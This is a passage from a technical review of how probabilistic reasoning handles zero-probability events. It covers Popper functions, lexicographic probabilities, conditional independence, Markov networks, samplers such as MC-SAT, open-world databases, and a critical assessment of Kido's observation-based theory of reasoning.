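In the altered table from the first section, the four worlds have probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0 and 0.3, so conditioning on rain and dry ground gives 0/0. A repair must either get the missing value from another source or prevent the zero. Zeros also invalidate some theorems about graphs and trap some sampling algorithms, even when nobody conditions on them.

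### Starting from conditional probability

The ratio computes conditional probabilities from unconditional ones. In the 1930s Karl Popper and Bruno de Finetti reversed the order and took P(A | B) as basic. A Popper function assigns a number to pairs of sentences under three rules:

1. P(B | B) = 1.
2. For any fixed condition, the probabilities follow the ordinary rules, including addition for sentences that exclude each other.
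3. P(A and B | C) = P(A | B and C) × P(B | C).

The unconditional probability of A is its probability given a logical truth. If C is a logical truth, the third rule gives the ratio whenever P(B) > 0. When P(B) = 0, the third rule does not fix P(A | B), but the other two rules still apply to it. Halpern's version of these rules, in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, does not allow a contradiction as a condition, so contradictory premises need another method, such as the limit in the next section.

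The tables of a Bayesian network already resemble a Popper function. The row for P(wet | rain and sprinkler) contains a number even if the sprinkler never runs in the rain. But computing the joint distribution multiplies that number by 0, so an algorithm that works from the joint distribution cannot recover it.

### A distribution in reserve

A lexicographic probability system is a sequence of distributions. To condition on a sentence, we find the first distribution that gives it positive probability and apply the usual ratio formula in that distribution. Suppose we divide the rain in the altered table into brief and long showers, and add a second distribution for the case to which the first gives probability zero.

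| World | Main distribution | Reserve distribution |
|---|---|---|
| No rain, dry | 0.5 | 0 |
| No rain, wet | 0.2 | 0 |
| Brief rain, wet | 0.1 | 0 |
| Long rain, wet | 0.2 | 0 |
| Brief rain, dry | 0 | 0.9 |
| Long rain, dry | 0 | 0.1 |

Rain has probability 0.3 in the main distribution, so P(brief | rain) = 0.1/0.3 = 1/3. Rain on dry ground has probability 0 there, so we use the reserve instead and get P(brief | rain and dry) = 0.9. We can get the same answer by multiplying the reserve by an infinitesimal ε, a positive number smaller than every positive real number, and adding it to the main distribution. The conditional probability is then 0.9ε/(0.9ε + 0.1ε) = 0.9.

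Halpern compares the sequence to a list of hypotheses about how the world works. When we observe something the current hypothesis rules out, we move to the next. With finitely many worlds, these sequences match Popper functions one to one, provided no two distributions in a sequence give positive probability to the same world. Without this condition, a sequence can contain more information than a Popper function. For example, if two worlds each have probability 1/2 in the main distribution and the reserve favours one of them, the reserve breaks ties between bets, which a Popper function cannot do. *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability* (Brickhill and Horsten, 2016) connects both approaches with a type of infinitesimal probability and concludes that all three are interchangeable "in a good sense".

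De Finetti's followers number the distributions from 0 and define the zero layer of a sentence as the number of the first distribution that gives it positive probability. Rain is in layer 0 and rain on dry ground is in layer 1, while a contradiction has an infinite layer. In *Default Logic in a Coherent Setting*, Coletti, Scozzafava and Vantaggi point out that layers follow the same rules as the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's degrees of disbelief. For example, the layer of "A or B" is the lower of the layers of A and B.

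Layers also fix a fault in the linear programme for probability intervals. When the programme can give rain probability 0, it accepts P(wet | rain) = 0.9 and P(wet | rain) = 0.5 at the same time. Coletti and colleagues' coherence test solves a second system for the conditions that got probability 0, then a third if necessary. In the second system rain must have probability 1, so "rain and wet" would need probability 0.9 and 0.5 at once, and the test detects the contradiction.

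The same method applies to rules with exceptions, where P(flies | bird) = 1 is read as "birds normally fly". This is coherent with "penguins normally do not fly" and "every penguin is a bird", because the main distribution contains only birds that fly and the reserve contains the penguins. Penguins have probability 0 in the main distribution, so the ratio alone would leave the statement about them undefined.

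Independence needs a new definition too. By the product rule, a sentence with probability 0 is independent of every sentence, even one that it excludes. For example, if A is "rain on dry ground" and B is "wet ground", they pass the test because 0 = 0 × 0.5. *Null Events and Stochastical Independence* (Coletti and Scozzafava, 1998) adds a condition when A has probability 0: "A and B" must be in the same layer as "A and not B". In the example, "A and B" is a contradiction and "A and not B" is in layer 1, so the two sentences are dependent. The disadvantage is that independence is no longer symmetric, since A can be independent of B while B depends on A.

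### Is the ratio wrong or only silent?

Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, argues that the ratio P(A ∧ B)/P(B) is an inadequate account of conditional probability, because some conditional probabilities have obvious values even when the ratio is undefined. For example, if we learn that a die landed odd, the probability that it landed even becomes 0, but the probability that it landed even, given that it landed even, is surely still 1.

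Requiring a rational person to give positive probability to everything possible does not solve the problem. Hájek argues that this requirement would make ordinary learning irrational, because conditioning on evidence gives probability 0 to whatever the evidence excludes. Real-valued probabilities also cannot meet the requirement when there are uncountably many mutually exclusive outcomes, such as the exact landing points of an infinitely fine dart. At most two of these outcomes can have probability 1/2 or more, at most three can have 1/3 or more, and so on, so uncountably many must have probability 0.

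Myrvold (2014), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, questions how obvious the missing values are. Suppose the dart lands uniformly between 0 and 1. Hájek takes the probability that it hit 1/4, given that it hit either 1/4 or 3/4, to be 1/2. Myrvold describes the same throw by the square root of the landing point, so the two candidates become 0.5 and 0.87. The probability density of the square root is 1.73 times as high at 0.87 as at 0.5. Comparing equally narrow windows around the two values therefore gives the lower one probability 1/2.73, or 0.37, whereas the same method gives 0.5 under the original description.

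This ambiguity is a version of the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox, in which different ways of approaching an event of probability 0 give different limits. *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (2026) shows that even if we choose the windows in advance, the resulting limits may not form a coherent conditional distribution. Myrvold concludes that the "obvious" answers come from a symmetry we choose to impose, and that probabilities conditional on such events are mostly more trouble than they are worth.

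Myrvold's reply is strong for darts but weaker for the die, where no limit is involved. However, the rules for Popper functions that set the probability of "even" given "even" to 1 do not determine the probability of a six given "even". The natural answer, 1/3, comes from the distribution we had before we learned that the die landed odd. A program that may have to withdraw evidence should therefore keep its earlier distribution in reserve.

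### Three copies of one coin

Suppose we toss a fair coin and write the result on three cards. The only worlds with positive probability are "all heads" and "all tails", with probability 1/2 each. Once we have seen the third card, the first is certain, so seeing the second adds no information about it. The first card is therefore independent of the second given the third, and by the same reasoning it is independent of the third given the second. But it is not independent of the other two together.

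This breaks an inference rule called Intersection:

if A is independent of B given C, and A is independent of C given B, then A is independent of B and C together.

The rule holds in every positive distribution. *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (Boege, 2025) shows that for three yes-or-no variables, the rule can fail only if at least four of the eight worlds have probability 0, in one of two patterns. In both patterns, B determines C and C determines B.

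Full positivity is sufficient for Intersection but not necessary. Intersection holds for every A if the graph of compatible values of B and C is connected. This graph has a point for each value of B and each value of C, and a line joins two points if their values can occur together. In the altered table, dry ground occurs only with no rain, and wet ground occurs with both rain and no rain, so the graph is connected despite the zero. If the ground were wet exactly when it rained, the graph would have two separate parts and Intersection could fail.

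This failure matters for programs that learn a graph from data. One method joins two variables if they are dependent given all the others. For the three cards, it would draw no edges, as if the cards were unrelated. Another method finds each variable's Markov blanket, the smallest set of variables that makes it independent of the rest. Schlüter notes that combining the blankets gives the right graph for positive distributions. But either of the other two cards is a blanket for the first, so the method has no unique answer here.

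Similar problems arise with continuous quantities. In an example from *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (Peters, 2014), A lies between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2, B is A plus a small error, and X depends only on whether B is positive and on an error of its own. A and B always have the same sign, so once we know one, the other gives no further information about X. The data therefore fit both a graph where B influences X and one where A does, and Peters knew of no method that could recover the right one from observations alone.

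### The Hammersley–Clifford theorem

An undirected graph can describe the independences in a distribution, where each variable is independent of all the others given its neighbours. It can also describe a factorisation, where the distribution is a product of functions, one for each clique (a set of variables that are all neighbours of one another). Any distribution with the factorisation has the independences. The Hammersley–Clifford theorem, from an unpublished manuscript of 1971, states that any positive distribution with the independences also has the factorisation.

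The usual proof constructs the functions from logarithms of the probabilities of worlds. For two variables, the logarithm of their joint function is

ln P(both) − ln P(rain only) − ln P(wet only) + ln P(neither).

The ten observations give ln(0.3 × 0.4/(0.1 × 0.2)) = ln 6 = 1.79. This is the weight of "if rain then wet" in the Markov logic network that reproduces the table. If rain and wet were independent, the expression would be 0 and the pair would need no function of its own. With more variables, the functions for sets that contain non-neighbours are 0 for the same reason, so only the functions for cliques remain. But if "rain only" has probability 0, its logarithm is undefined and the construction fails.

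Sometimes no other construction works either, as John Moussouris showed in 1974 with four yes-or-no variables in a ring. We can picture them as lamps. The lamps switch on one at a time, from lamp 1 to lamp 4, then switch off in the same order. This gives eight stages, each with probability 1/8:

| Stage | Lamp 1 | Lamp 2 | Lamp 3 | Lamp 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off | off |
| 2 | on | off | off | off |
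| 3 | on | on | off | off |
| 4 | on | on | on | off |
| 5 | on | on | on | on |
| 6 | off | on | on | on |
| 7 | off | off | on | on |
| 8 | off | off | off | on |

Lamps 1 and 3 are independent given lamps 2 and 4, because the states of 2 and 4 always determine the state of either 1 or 3. For example, if 2 and 4 are both off, lamp 3 must be off. Similarly, lamps 2 and 4 are independent given lamps 1 and 3. The distribution therefore has all the independences of the ring.

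The cliques of the ring are its four pairs of neighbours, so a factorisation would have one function for each pair. Every pair of neighbours shows all four combinations of on and off at some stage, so no function could be 0. Their product would then be positive in all 16 worlds, but eight of them, such as "only lamp 2 is on", have probability 0, so no factorisation over the ring exists. A Markov logic network whose formulas each mention only neighbouring lamps therefore cannot represent this distribution, even with hard formulas.

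Bayesian networks do not have this problem, because their factorisation comes from the chain rule, which also holds when some worlds have probability 0. If a combination of parent values is impossible, its row in the conditional probability table can contain any numbers.

### Samplers that get stuck

Gibbs sampling can get stuck because it changes only one atomic sentence at a time. Suppose the ground is wet exactly when it rains, and the probability of rain is 0.5. If the sampler starts with no rain and dry ground, it redraws rain given dry ground and always gets no rain, then redraws wet given no rain and always gets dry ground. It would have to change both sentences at once to reach the world with rain and wet ground. It therefore estimates the probability of rain as 0, or as 1 if it starts with rain and wet ground.

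A very large finite weight is little better. If "wet exactly when it rains" has weight 10, each step has a probability of 1/(1 + e^10), or about one in 22,000, of leaving a world that satisfies the formula. The estimate eventually converges to the correct value, but this may take too long to be practical.

MC-SAT, which Hoifung Poon and Pedro Domingos introduced in 2006, can jump between distant worlds. It works on clauses, which are sentences joined by "or", with positive weights. *Lifted Graphical Models* (2011) describes it as a form of slice sampling, which uses extra random variables to pick a set of worlds and then draws uniformly from that set. Each step has two parts:

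1. Go through the clauses that the current world satisfies, and select each one with probability 1 − e^(−w), where w is its weight. The step always selects hard clauses.
2. Draw the next world uniformly from all the worlds that satisfy every selected clause.

When rain and wet ground must coincide, the hard clauses allow only "neither" and "both", and each step picks either with probability 1/2. The sampler also gives the right probabilities with soft clauses. If "if rain then wet" has e^w = 3, a step selects the clause with probability 2/3 if it is currently satisfied. The step can end in "rain only" only if it has not selected the clause, and then does so with probability 1/4. The long-run share v of "rain only" therefore satisfies v = (1 − v) × 1/3 × 1/4 + v × 1/4, which gives v = 0.1, as in the section on Markov logic.

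Poon and Domingos tested MC-SAT on matching duplicate records and classifying linked objects. It greatly outperformed Gibbs sampling and simulated tempering across a broad range of problem sizes and degrees of determinism. Simulated tempering sometimes flattens the distribution so that the sampler can move. *Tuffy* (2011) describes MC-SAT as the state of the art for estimating probabilities in Markov logic.

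The uniform draw is the difficult part, because even finding one world that satisfies a list of clauses is NP-hard. MC-SAT therefore calls SampleSAT, a search program that draws only approximately uniformly, but the guarantee that the estimates converge to the right values assumes an exactly uniform draw. *Learning Markov Random Fields for Combinatorial Structures via Sampling* (2022) lists later programs for sampling the solutions of logical formulas. Some, such as UniGen and CMSGen, are designed for uniform draws and could replace SampleSAT, while WAPS and WeightGen draw solutions according to weights.

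MC-SAT also needs explicit clauses. *Prune Sampling* (2019) points out that translating a Bayesian network into clauses takes a lot of memory and loses the graph structure. It adapts MC-SAT to work on the network directly. In a neural Markov logic network, a neural network scores the worlds, so any strict rule is implicit in its parameters and there are no clauses to select. *Neural Markov Logic Networks* (2019) therefore avoids strict rules by reversing the truth value of each atomic sentence in the training data with small probability.

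The noise makes Gibbs sampling usable, but the model learns a distorted distribution. If rain and wet ground always coincide and we flip the truth value of each independently with probability 0.05, they differ in 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of the training worlds. *Parallel Noising in Neural Markov Logic Networks* (2026) criticises this approach because the model can only approximate a rule that has no exceptions.

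### Facts that nobody recorded

Many zero probabilities come from the closed-world assumption, under which the probabilistic databases described earlier give every unlisted fact probability 0. In the school database, a missing enrolment may mean that a student does not take the course or that nobody entered the record. If a teacher reports that this student attended the course, the evidence has probability 0.

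In 2016 İsmail İlkan Ceylan, Adnan Darwiche and Guy Van den Broeck proposed open-world probabilistic databases, in which an unlisted fact may have any probability from 0 up to a threshold λ. As *On Constrained Open-World Probabilistic Databases* (2019) explains, each way of filling in these probabilities is a "completion" of the database, and a query returns the interval of its probabilities over all completions. If the query uses only "and", "or" and "there is", adding facts cannot make it less probable, so the lower bound is the closed-world answer and the upper bound comes from giving every missing fact probability λ. For queries in full first-order logic, computing the interval is intractable in general.

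Suppose Carol is diligent with probability 0.5, the school has two courses, and the database lists no enrolments for Carol. The closed-world probability that Carol is diligent and takes some course is 0. With λ = 0.1, the upper bound is 0.5 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.095, so the interval is [0, 0.095].

These intervals can become very wide as missing facts accumulate. With 1,000 students like Carol and a threshold of 0.001, the probability that at least one is diligent and takes a course has an upper bound of 0.63. *On Constrained Open-World Probabilistic Databases* narrows such intervals by restricting which completions are allowed. A constant threshold λ fails when there are infinitely many possible facts, because if independent facts each had probability λ, infinitely many of them would be true. *Probabilistic Databases with an Infinite Open-World Assumption* (2018) extends completions to this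 case and preserves the original probabilities among the worlds the database already allowed.

An open world does not completely remove the 0/0 problem either. The closed-world database is one of the completions, so some distributions in the set still give the teacher's report probability 0. To condition on the report, we have to leave those distributions out.

Smoothing, the repair used earlier for Bayesian networks, adds a fixed amount to every count. In the altered table, the ten observations have counts of 5, 2, 0 and 3. Adding 1 to each gives 6, 3, 1 and 4 out of 14, so "rain only" has probability 0.07 and P(wet | rain) falls from 1 to 0.8. Every query then has one answer, and any consistent evidence has positive probability.

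Smoothing works badly when there are many worlds. With ten observations of five binary weather variables, adding 1 to each of the 32 counts gives at least 22/42 of the probability, or 52%, to worlds that nobody has observed. Adding 0.1 instead reduces this to 17% if all ten observations were different, but the counts don't determine which amount is right. Smoothing also gives positive probability to impossible worlds, such as one with a penguin that is not a bird, unless someone excludes them first.

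The amount added in smoothing does not affect the answer to the query that gave 0/0. If we smooth the six worlds with brief and long rain, "brief rain, dry" and "long rain, dry" get the same count however little we add, so P(brief | rain and dry) is always 1/2. Smoothing by a tiny amount is therefore almost the same as keeping a reserve distribution that treats all unobserved worlds as equally likely. A deliberately chosen reserve can give 0.9 instead and leaves the main distribution unchanged, but someone has to supply it. An open-world interval needs only a threshold, but it may be too wide to act on.

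## Computing probabilities directly from stored observations

Hiroyuki Kido's theory combines learning and reasoning in one calculation, whereas other systems usually learn tables or weights from data first and then reason with them. The theory can avoid dividing zero by zero using only the stored observations and one parameter. Kido also aims to do without independence assumptions and to reason from contradictory premises.

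### From a sum over worlds to a sum over observations

The theory starts from three definitions.

1. Each of the K observations has probability 1/K.
2. Each observation supports exactly one world.
3. Given a world, each sentence has the truth value it has in that world with probability μ, and the opposite value with probability 1 − μ, independently of the other sentences.

With μ = 1, every sentence has its ordinary truth value, as in classical logic. The definitions give the probability of a sentence S as a double sum:

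P(S) = sum over worlds of P(S | world) × sum over observations of P(world | observation) × 1/K.

The order of the two sums can be reversed. For any one observation, P(world | observation) is 1 for the world it supports and 0 for all the others, so the sum over worlds has only one term left:

P(S) = (1/K) × sum over observations of P(S | the world that the observation supports).

The first formula sums over 2^n worlds for n atomic sentences, while the second sums over K observations. Nine of the ten observations about rain and wet ground support worlds where "if rain then wet" is true, so the sentence has probability 0.9μ + 0.1(1 − μ). With μ = 1 this is 0.9, as before.

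The probability of a world is its share of the observations, which is also the maximum-likelihood estimate. Adding a new observation does not require reprocessing the earlier ones. Kido (2023), in *A Simple Generative Model of Logical Reasoning and Statistical Learning*, gives the example of ten observations that include three birds, all of which fly, so "If it is a bird, it flies" has probability 1. An eleventh observation, of a flightless bird, lowers this to (10 × 1 + 0)/11, or about 0.91.

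Kido presents this as proof that tractable reasoning needs no independence assumptions. The claim is correct, but the reasoning is tractable because K observations support at most K worlds, and a sum can skip every other world because its probability is 0. Storing a joint distribution as a list of its nonzero entries avoids the same computation. Computation time is linear in K only if we already know which world each observation supports. Otherwise, Kido notes, it grows with K times the number of atomic sentences, because we must determine each sentence's truth value for each observation.

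### Four kinds of premises

The conditional probability of a conclusion given some premises is a ratio of two such sums. The following table shows the probability of wet ground in four cases. The altered table has probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0 and 0.3, where nobody has seen rain on dry ground.

| Premises | Data | P(wet), μ = 1 | P(wet), μ approaching 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| rain | ten observations | 0.75 | 0.75 |
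| rain | altered table | 1 | 1 |
| rain, wet, not wet | ten observations | 0/0 | 0.75 |
| rain, not wet | altered table | 0/0 | 0.375 |

In the first row, every world that makes the premise true has been observed. A conclusion then has probability 1 exactly when it follows logically from the premises, as the first section explained.

The second row has an unobserved world, "rain only". Kido calls a conclusion an empirical consequence of some premises if it is true in every observed world where all the premises are true. In the altered table, "wet" is an empirical consequence of "rain", although it does not follow logically. Kido proves that, with μ = 1, a conclusion has probability 1 exactly when it is an empirical consequence, provided at least one observation makes all the premises true. Every logical consequence is also an empirical one, but the reverse can fail. One more observation can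 remove an empirical consequence, as the flightless bird did.

### Contradictory premises

No world makes "rain", "wet" and "not wet" all true, so μ = 1 gives 0/0. Kido instead computes the ratio with μ slightly below 1 and then lets μ approach 1. If t of the n premises are true in a world, the probability of the premises given that world is

μ^t × (1 − μ)^(n − t).

Each false premise contributes a factor of 1 − μ, which approaches 0. When we divide the numerator and denominator by the smallest power of 1 − μ that occurs, only the observed worlds with the most true premises keep a positive weight. Their probabilities are proportional to their frequencies.

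For "rain", "wet" and "not wet", two premises are true in "rain only" and "both", and one is true in each of the other worlds. The first two worlds have frequencies 0.1 and 0.3, so P(rain) = 1 and P(wet) = 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. We can see the same thing from the formula. In every world, exactly one of "wet" and "not wet" is true, so together they contribute the factor μ(1 − μ) everywhere and cancel out. What remains is

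P(rain | rain, wet, not wet) = (0.4μ² + 0.6(1 − μ)²)/(0.4μ + 0.6(1 − μ)),

which is 0.79 when μ = 0.9, 0.98 when μ = 0.99, and 1 in the limit. Similarly, the premises "rain" and "not rain" cancel each other, and wet ground keeps its original probability of 0.5.

Kido describes the limit in terms of consistent subsets of the premises. Suppose the premises are "rain", "wet", "if rain then wet" and "not wet". The first three form the largest consistent subset, so the answer comes from the world "both", and "not wet" has no effect. In general, if every world that satisfies a largest consistent subset has been observed, a conclusion has probability 1 exactly when it follows logically from each of the largest consistent subsets.

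"Largest" means having the most sentences. Many logicians would also consider the subset "rain" and "not wet", because it cannot be extended without a contradiction, but Kido's rule excludes it because it has only two members.

Kido also defines a yes-or-no version, in which we accept a conclusion if its probability reaches some threshold above 0.5. Explosion fails for every such threshold, since a contradictory pair does not change the probability of an unlikely sentence. A familiar drawback of thresholds below 1 is that we can accept two sentences but reject their conjunction. This happens in the ten observations with a threshold of 0.8, since "if rain then wet" has probability 0.9 and "if wet then rain" has 0.8, but their conjunction has only 0.7.

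### Consistent premises that nobody has observed

Premises can be consistent and still have probability 0. Kido argues that this describes most human disagreements better than contradiction does, because people leave so much unsaid. For example, someone claims that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird, and someone else replies that Tweety is a penguin. The statements are logically consistent, but their joint probability is 0 because nobody has seen a flying penguin.

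The same limit gives an answer here, using the largest subsets of the premises that some observation satisfies. Suppose the stored observations contain 90 ordinary birds that fly and ten penguins that do not. Each of the 100 observations satisfies two of the three premises "bird", "flies" and "penguin", so the probability that Tweety flies is 0.9. This result depends only on the frequencies, although most people would also want to know which speaker had seen Tweety.

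In the last row of the table of four cases, the premises are "rain" and "not wet". "Neither" and "both" each satisfy one premise and "wet only" satisfies none, so the probability of wet ground is 0.3/(0.5 + 0.3) = 0.375. Kido's limit gives this number without a reserve distribution, but only by assuming that one of the two premises is wrong, whereas a reserve distribution describes the world if it really is raining on dry ground.

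Suppose the only premise in Kido's method is a report of rain, and no stored observation includes rain. The report is false in every observed world, so it reduces all their weights equally and cancels out. The probability of rain given rain is then 0, which the rules for Popper functions forbid. However reliable a report of something new is, the probability that it happened stays at 0 until someone stores an observation of it.

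### A Markov logic network in disguise

The formula for contradictory premises is closely related to Markov logic. We can rewrite μ^t × (1 − μ)^(n − t) as (1 − μ)^n × (μ/(1 − μ))^t. The first factor is the same for every world and cancels, which leaves

weight of a world = observed frequency × exp(w × number of true premises), with w = ln(μ/(1 − μ)).

This is the distribution of a Markov logic network in which every premise has the same weight w, multiplied by the observed frequency of each world. A value of μ = 0.75 corresponds to w = ln 3 ≈ 1.10, and w increases without limit as μ approaches 1. An ordinary network with these formulas lacks only the frequencies, which can also be written as weighted formulas, with hard formulas to exclude the unobserved worlds.

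As an example, take the inconsistent premises "rain", "if rain then wet" and "not wet", which appeared in the section on Markov logic.

| World | Observed frequency | True premises | Probability as μ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Wet only | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Rain only | 0.1 | 2 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.3 | 2 | 0.375 |

Rain has probability 0.5. A Markov logic network with three equal, very large weights and no frequencies would give each of the three remaining worlds probability 1/3, so rain would have probability 2/3.

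Markov logic networks with finite weights already accept contradictory formulas, although Kido (2023), in *Generative Logic with Time*, includes them among existing systems that assume consistency. Kido uses the same arithmetic to handle contradictions, but adds a way to take the starting probabilities of the worlds directly from data.

Kido's theory differs when μ stays below 1 because it applies the chance of a mismatch to the conclusion as well as the premises. If the worlds where a conclusion is true have total probability q, Kido gives the conclusion probability μq + (1 − μ)(1 − q). A sentence such as "rain or not rain", which is true in every world, then has probability μ instead of 1. Kido states that the theory satisfies the axioms of probability for any μ, but proves a version that requires only that a sentence's probabilities of being true and of being false sum to 1. The usual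 rule that logical truths have probability 1 holds only when μ is 1 or approaches it.

### Independent errors

Kido argues from classical logic that sentences are independent given a world, but the argument works only for μ = 1. When μ is below 1, a sentence's truth value can differ from the one its world assigns, and the third definition assumes that such mismatches occur independently. Logic does not imply this assumption, and the limit still depends on it.

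The wording of the premises affects the result here, although in logic neither their wording nor their order should matter. Suppose the premises are "neither" (short for "no rain and no wet ground"), "rain" and "wet". The world "both" makes two premises true and every other world makes one true, so P(rain) = 1. Joining the last two premises into "rain and wet" gives a logically equivalent list, but now the worlds "neither" and "both" each make one premise true, so P(rain) = 0.3/(0.4 + 0.3) = 0.43.

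Splitting a sentence can reflect a real difference in evidence. Two people who separately checked the sky and the ground deserve more weight than one person who wrote a single careless note. The theory cannot represent this difference, so it treats the number of sentences as the number of sources. It also counts repetitions, so the premises "rain", "rain" and "not rain" give rain probability 1, even if the second report is a copy of the first. The same problem arises with the two neighbours in the section on Bayesian networks.

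Using a separate μ for each premise would let a user trust some sources more than others. However, this would be equivalent to choosing the weights of a Markov logic network by hand, which has the difficulties described earlier.

### What the data must provide

Kido's definitions also require each observation to determine whether every atomic sentence is true, since an observation may support only one world. Kido considers this natural because different worlds exclude each other and real data contain more detail than any world does. However, patient records and surveys often have gaps. An observation that records rain but does not mention the ground fits two worlds, and someone has to choose between them, discard the record or use bounds as Ge and colleagues do.

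The main version of the theory gives all observations equal weight. Kido calls this the simplest case, so other weights are possible. Equal weights give the wrong frequencies if people record the weather mainly on rainy days or record the same event twice.

The most serious limitation is that unobserved worlds get probability 0. A thousand observations of thirty yes-or-no variables cover at most a thousand of more than a billion worlds, so a query with many premises will usually match no observation. A Bayesian network can still estimate the probability of a new combination, because it assumes that small tables learned from different observations can be multiplied together. Without such an assumption, we can only judge a new case by its similarity to old ones.

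### Recognising handwritten digits

Kido (2024), in *Inference of Abstraction for a Unified Account of Reasoning and Learning*, tests this on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Each image becomes a world with ten atomic sentences for the digits and 784 for the pixels. A pixel's sentence is true if the pixel's brightness is above 30 on a scale from 0 to 255. The premises are the 784 pixel values of a test image, and the conclusion is "the digit is i".

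A test image almost never has exactly the same pixels as a training image, so μ = 1 gives 0/0. As μ approaches 1, the answer comes from the training images that agree with the test image on the most pixels. If three images tie and two of them show a 7, then 7 has probability 2/3. The k-nearest-neighbour method similarly uses a vote among the k most similar images, but the user has to choose k.

With a fixed μ below 1, every training image contributes to the prediction, and each additional matching pixel multiplies an image's weight by μ/(1 − μ). Kido illustrates the effect with five training images. The closest is a 7, and the other four are 2s, each with one fewer matching pixel. The 2s together outweigh the 7 when 4(1 − μ) > μ, or μ < 0.8. In the limit as μ approaches 1, the prediction is 7 regardless of how many 2s there are.

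The experiment measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which for a given digit is the probability that a random image of that digit gets a higher score than a random image of another digit. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Kido reports that the method outperformed the nearest-neighbour baseline. According to Kido's earlier paper, the advantage of a fixed μ was greatest with few training images, and the choice of μ mattered less than the choice of k. As μ approached 1, the method overfitted, because so few training images tie for the closest match that one odd example can determine the answer, as it can when k = 1.

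The baseline was easy to beat on AUC because it gave the k neighbours equal votes, so it could produce only k + 1 different scores. Tied scores lower the AUC if finer ones would have put the images in the right order. A version that gives closer neighbours more votes would have been a fairer comparison. The weighting dates from 1976, when John Aitchison and Colin Aitken proposed it for classifying cases described by yes-or-no measurements.

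AUC also depends only on the ranking of the scores, so it does not measure whether they are good probabilities. One reason for doubt is that the probabilities of the ten digits can sum to more than 1. In the example with five images, μ = 0.8 gives the digits 2 and 7 probability 0.5 each and every other digit 0.2, for a total of 2.6. This happens because the method treats "the digit is 2" and "the digit is 7" as separate sentences, each with its own chance of a mismatch.

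The other reason is that the method counts neighbouring pixels as separate evidence, as naive Bayes does. With μ = 0.8, each matching pixel multiplies a training image's vote by 4, so an image with ten more matching pixels than another gets about a million times as many votes. A slightly thicker pen could easily change ten pixels. When it compares a new image with a stored one, the method therefore makes an independence assumption that Kido set out to avoid.

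Predicting from stored observations is slower than predicting with a small model. Comparing one test image with all the training images takes about 47 million pixel comparisons, while naive Bayes uses about 7,840 table entries, a number that does not grow with more training data.

Kido also used the method to generate images. Given only a digit, it produces the average of all the images of that digit. Given the top four of a test image's 28 rows, it completed a 2 and a 6 recognisably, but most of the other completions looked like an average of all the training images. With the top 16 rows, all ten completions looked reasonable. Kido judged these results by eye.

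All the tests described here are Kido's own, and the position paper *Beyond the Generative Paradigm* cites only Kido's earlier papers to support its claims about the theory. The tests consist of mathematical proofs, small worked examples and this one data set, which most classification methods handle well. A harder test would use records with missing values, or combinations that never occur in the training data, and would check the probabilities themselves.

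### Relations between individuals

The theory extends to sentences with "every" and "some". An example from Kido uses ten observations of who blames whom. In two of them, Alice and Bob each blame only themselves. In three, Alice blames both people and Bob blames only Alice. In the remaining five, both blame only Bob. Somebody blames Alice in the first five observations, and everybody blames Alice in three of those, so the probability that everybody blames Alice given that somebody does is 3/5.

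Now suppose we learn that neither of them blames themselves, which no observation shows. The second and third kinds of observation each satisfy half of this, so the probability that they blame each other is 3/8. (The paper prints 3/7, because its calculation gives the third kind four observations instead of five.)

A language with relations can have infinitely many worlds, so checking every world may never end. Kido contrasts this with using a finite list of observations, which always gives a finite sum. However, this sum shows only what holds in the observed worlds, which is easier to determine than what holds in every world. If a single world contains infinitely many objects, even checking one "every" sentence in it may never end.

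Kido has also used the method to find rules. In a small arithmetic puzzle, two sets of four numbers both fit the rule "top × left + right = bottom", so this rule has probability 1. Any other sentence that is true of both sets also has probability 1, including "left = left". Kido gets the useful rule by looking for a formula with few logical connectives, and leaves open how to search the infinitely many candidates.

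### Sequences over time

In *Generative Logic with Time*, an observation is a sequence of worlds. The example is a robot in a maze of 17 rooms. It has five recorded routes of three rooms each, but no map. For each room on a route, the record includes the obstacles the robot sensed to the north, east, south and west.

The robot first senses obstacles everywhere except to the east. Three of the five routes begin with this reading, so each of their three starting rooms has probability 1/3. A second reading leaves two routes, and a third leaves one, so the robot's location is then certain.

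The limit also handles faulty sensors. Suppose the north sensor fails to detect an obstacle at the first step, and no sensor detects anything at the second. No recorded route fits both readings. Three routes agree with five of the eight sensor values and the other two agree with four, so the robot treats the first three as equally likely candidates. If it takes another reading in the same room and the east sensor now detects an obstacle, the new reading contradicts the previous one but still reduces the candidates from three to two.

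The certainty after three correct readings is only as reliable as the five stored routes. Three of the rooms are on none of these routes, so the robot can never conclude that it is in one of them, whatever it senses. It also cannot combine the start of one route with the end of another. A hidden Markov model could, because it assumes that the next room depends only on the current one. This assumption may be false for a robot that remembers where it has been. Without it, though, the number of possible routes grows exponentially with their length, and a stored route is less and less likely to match.
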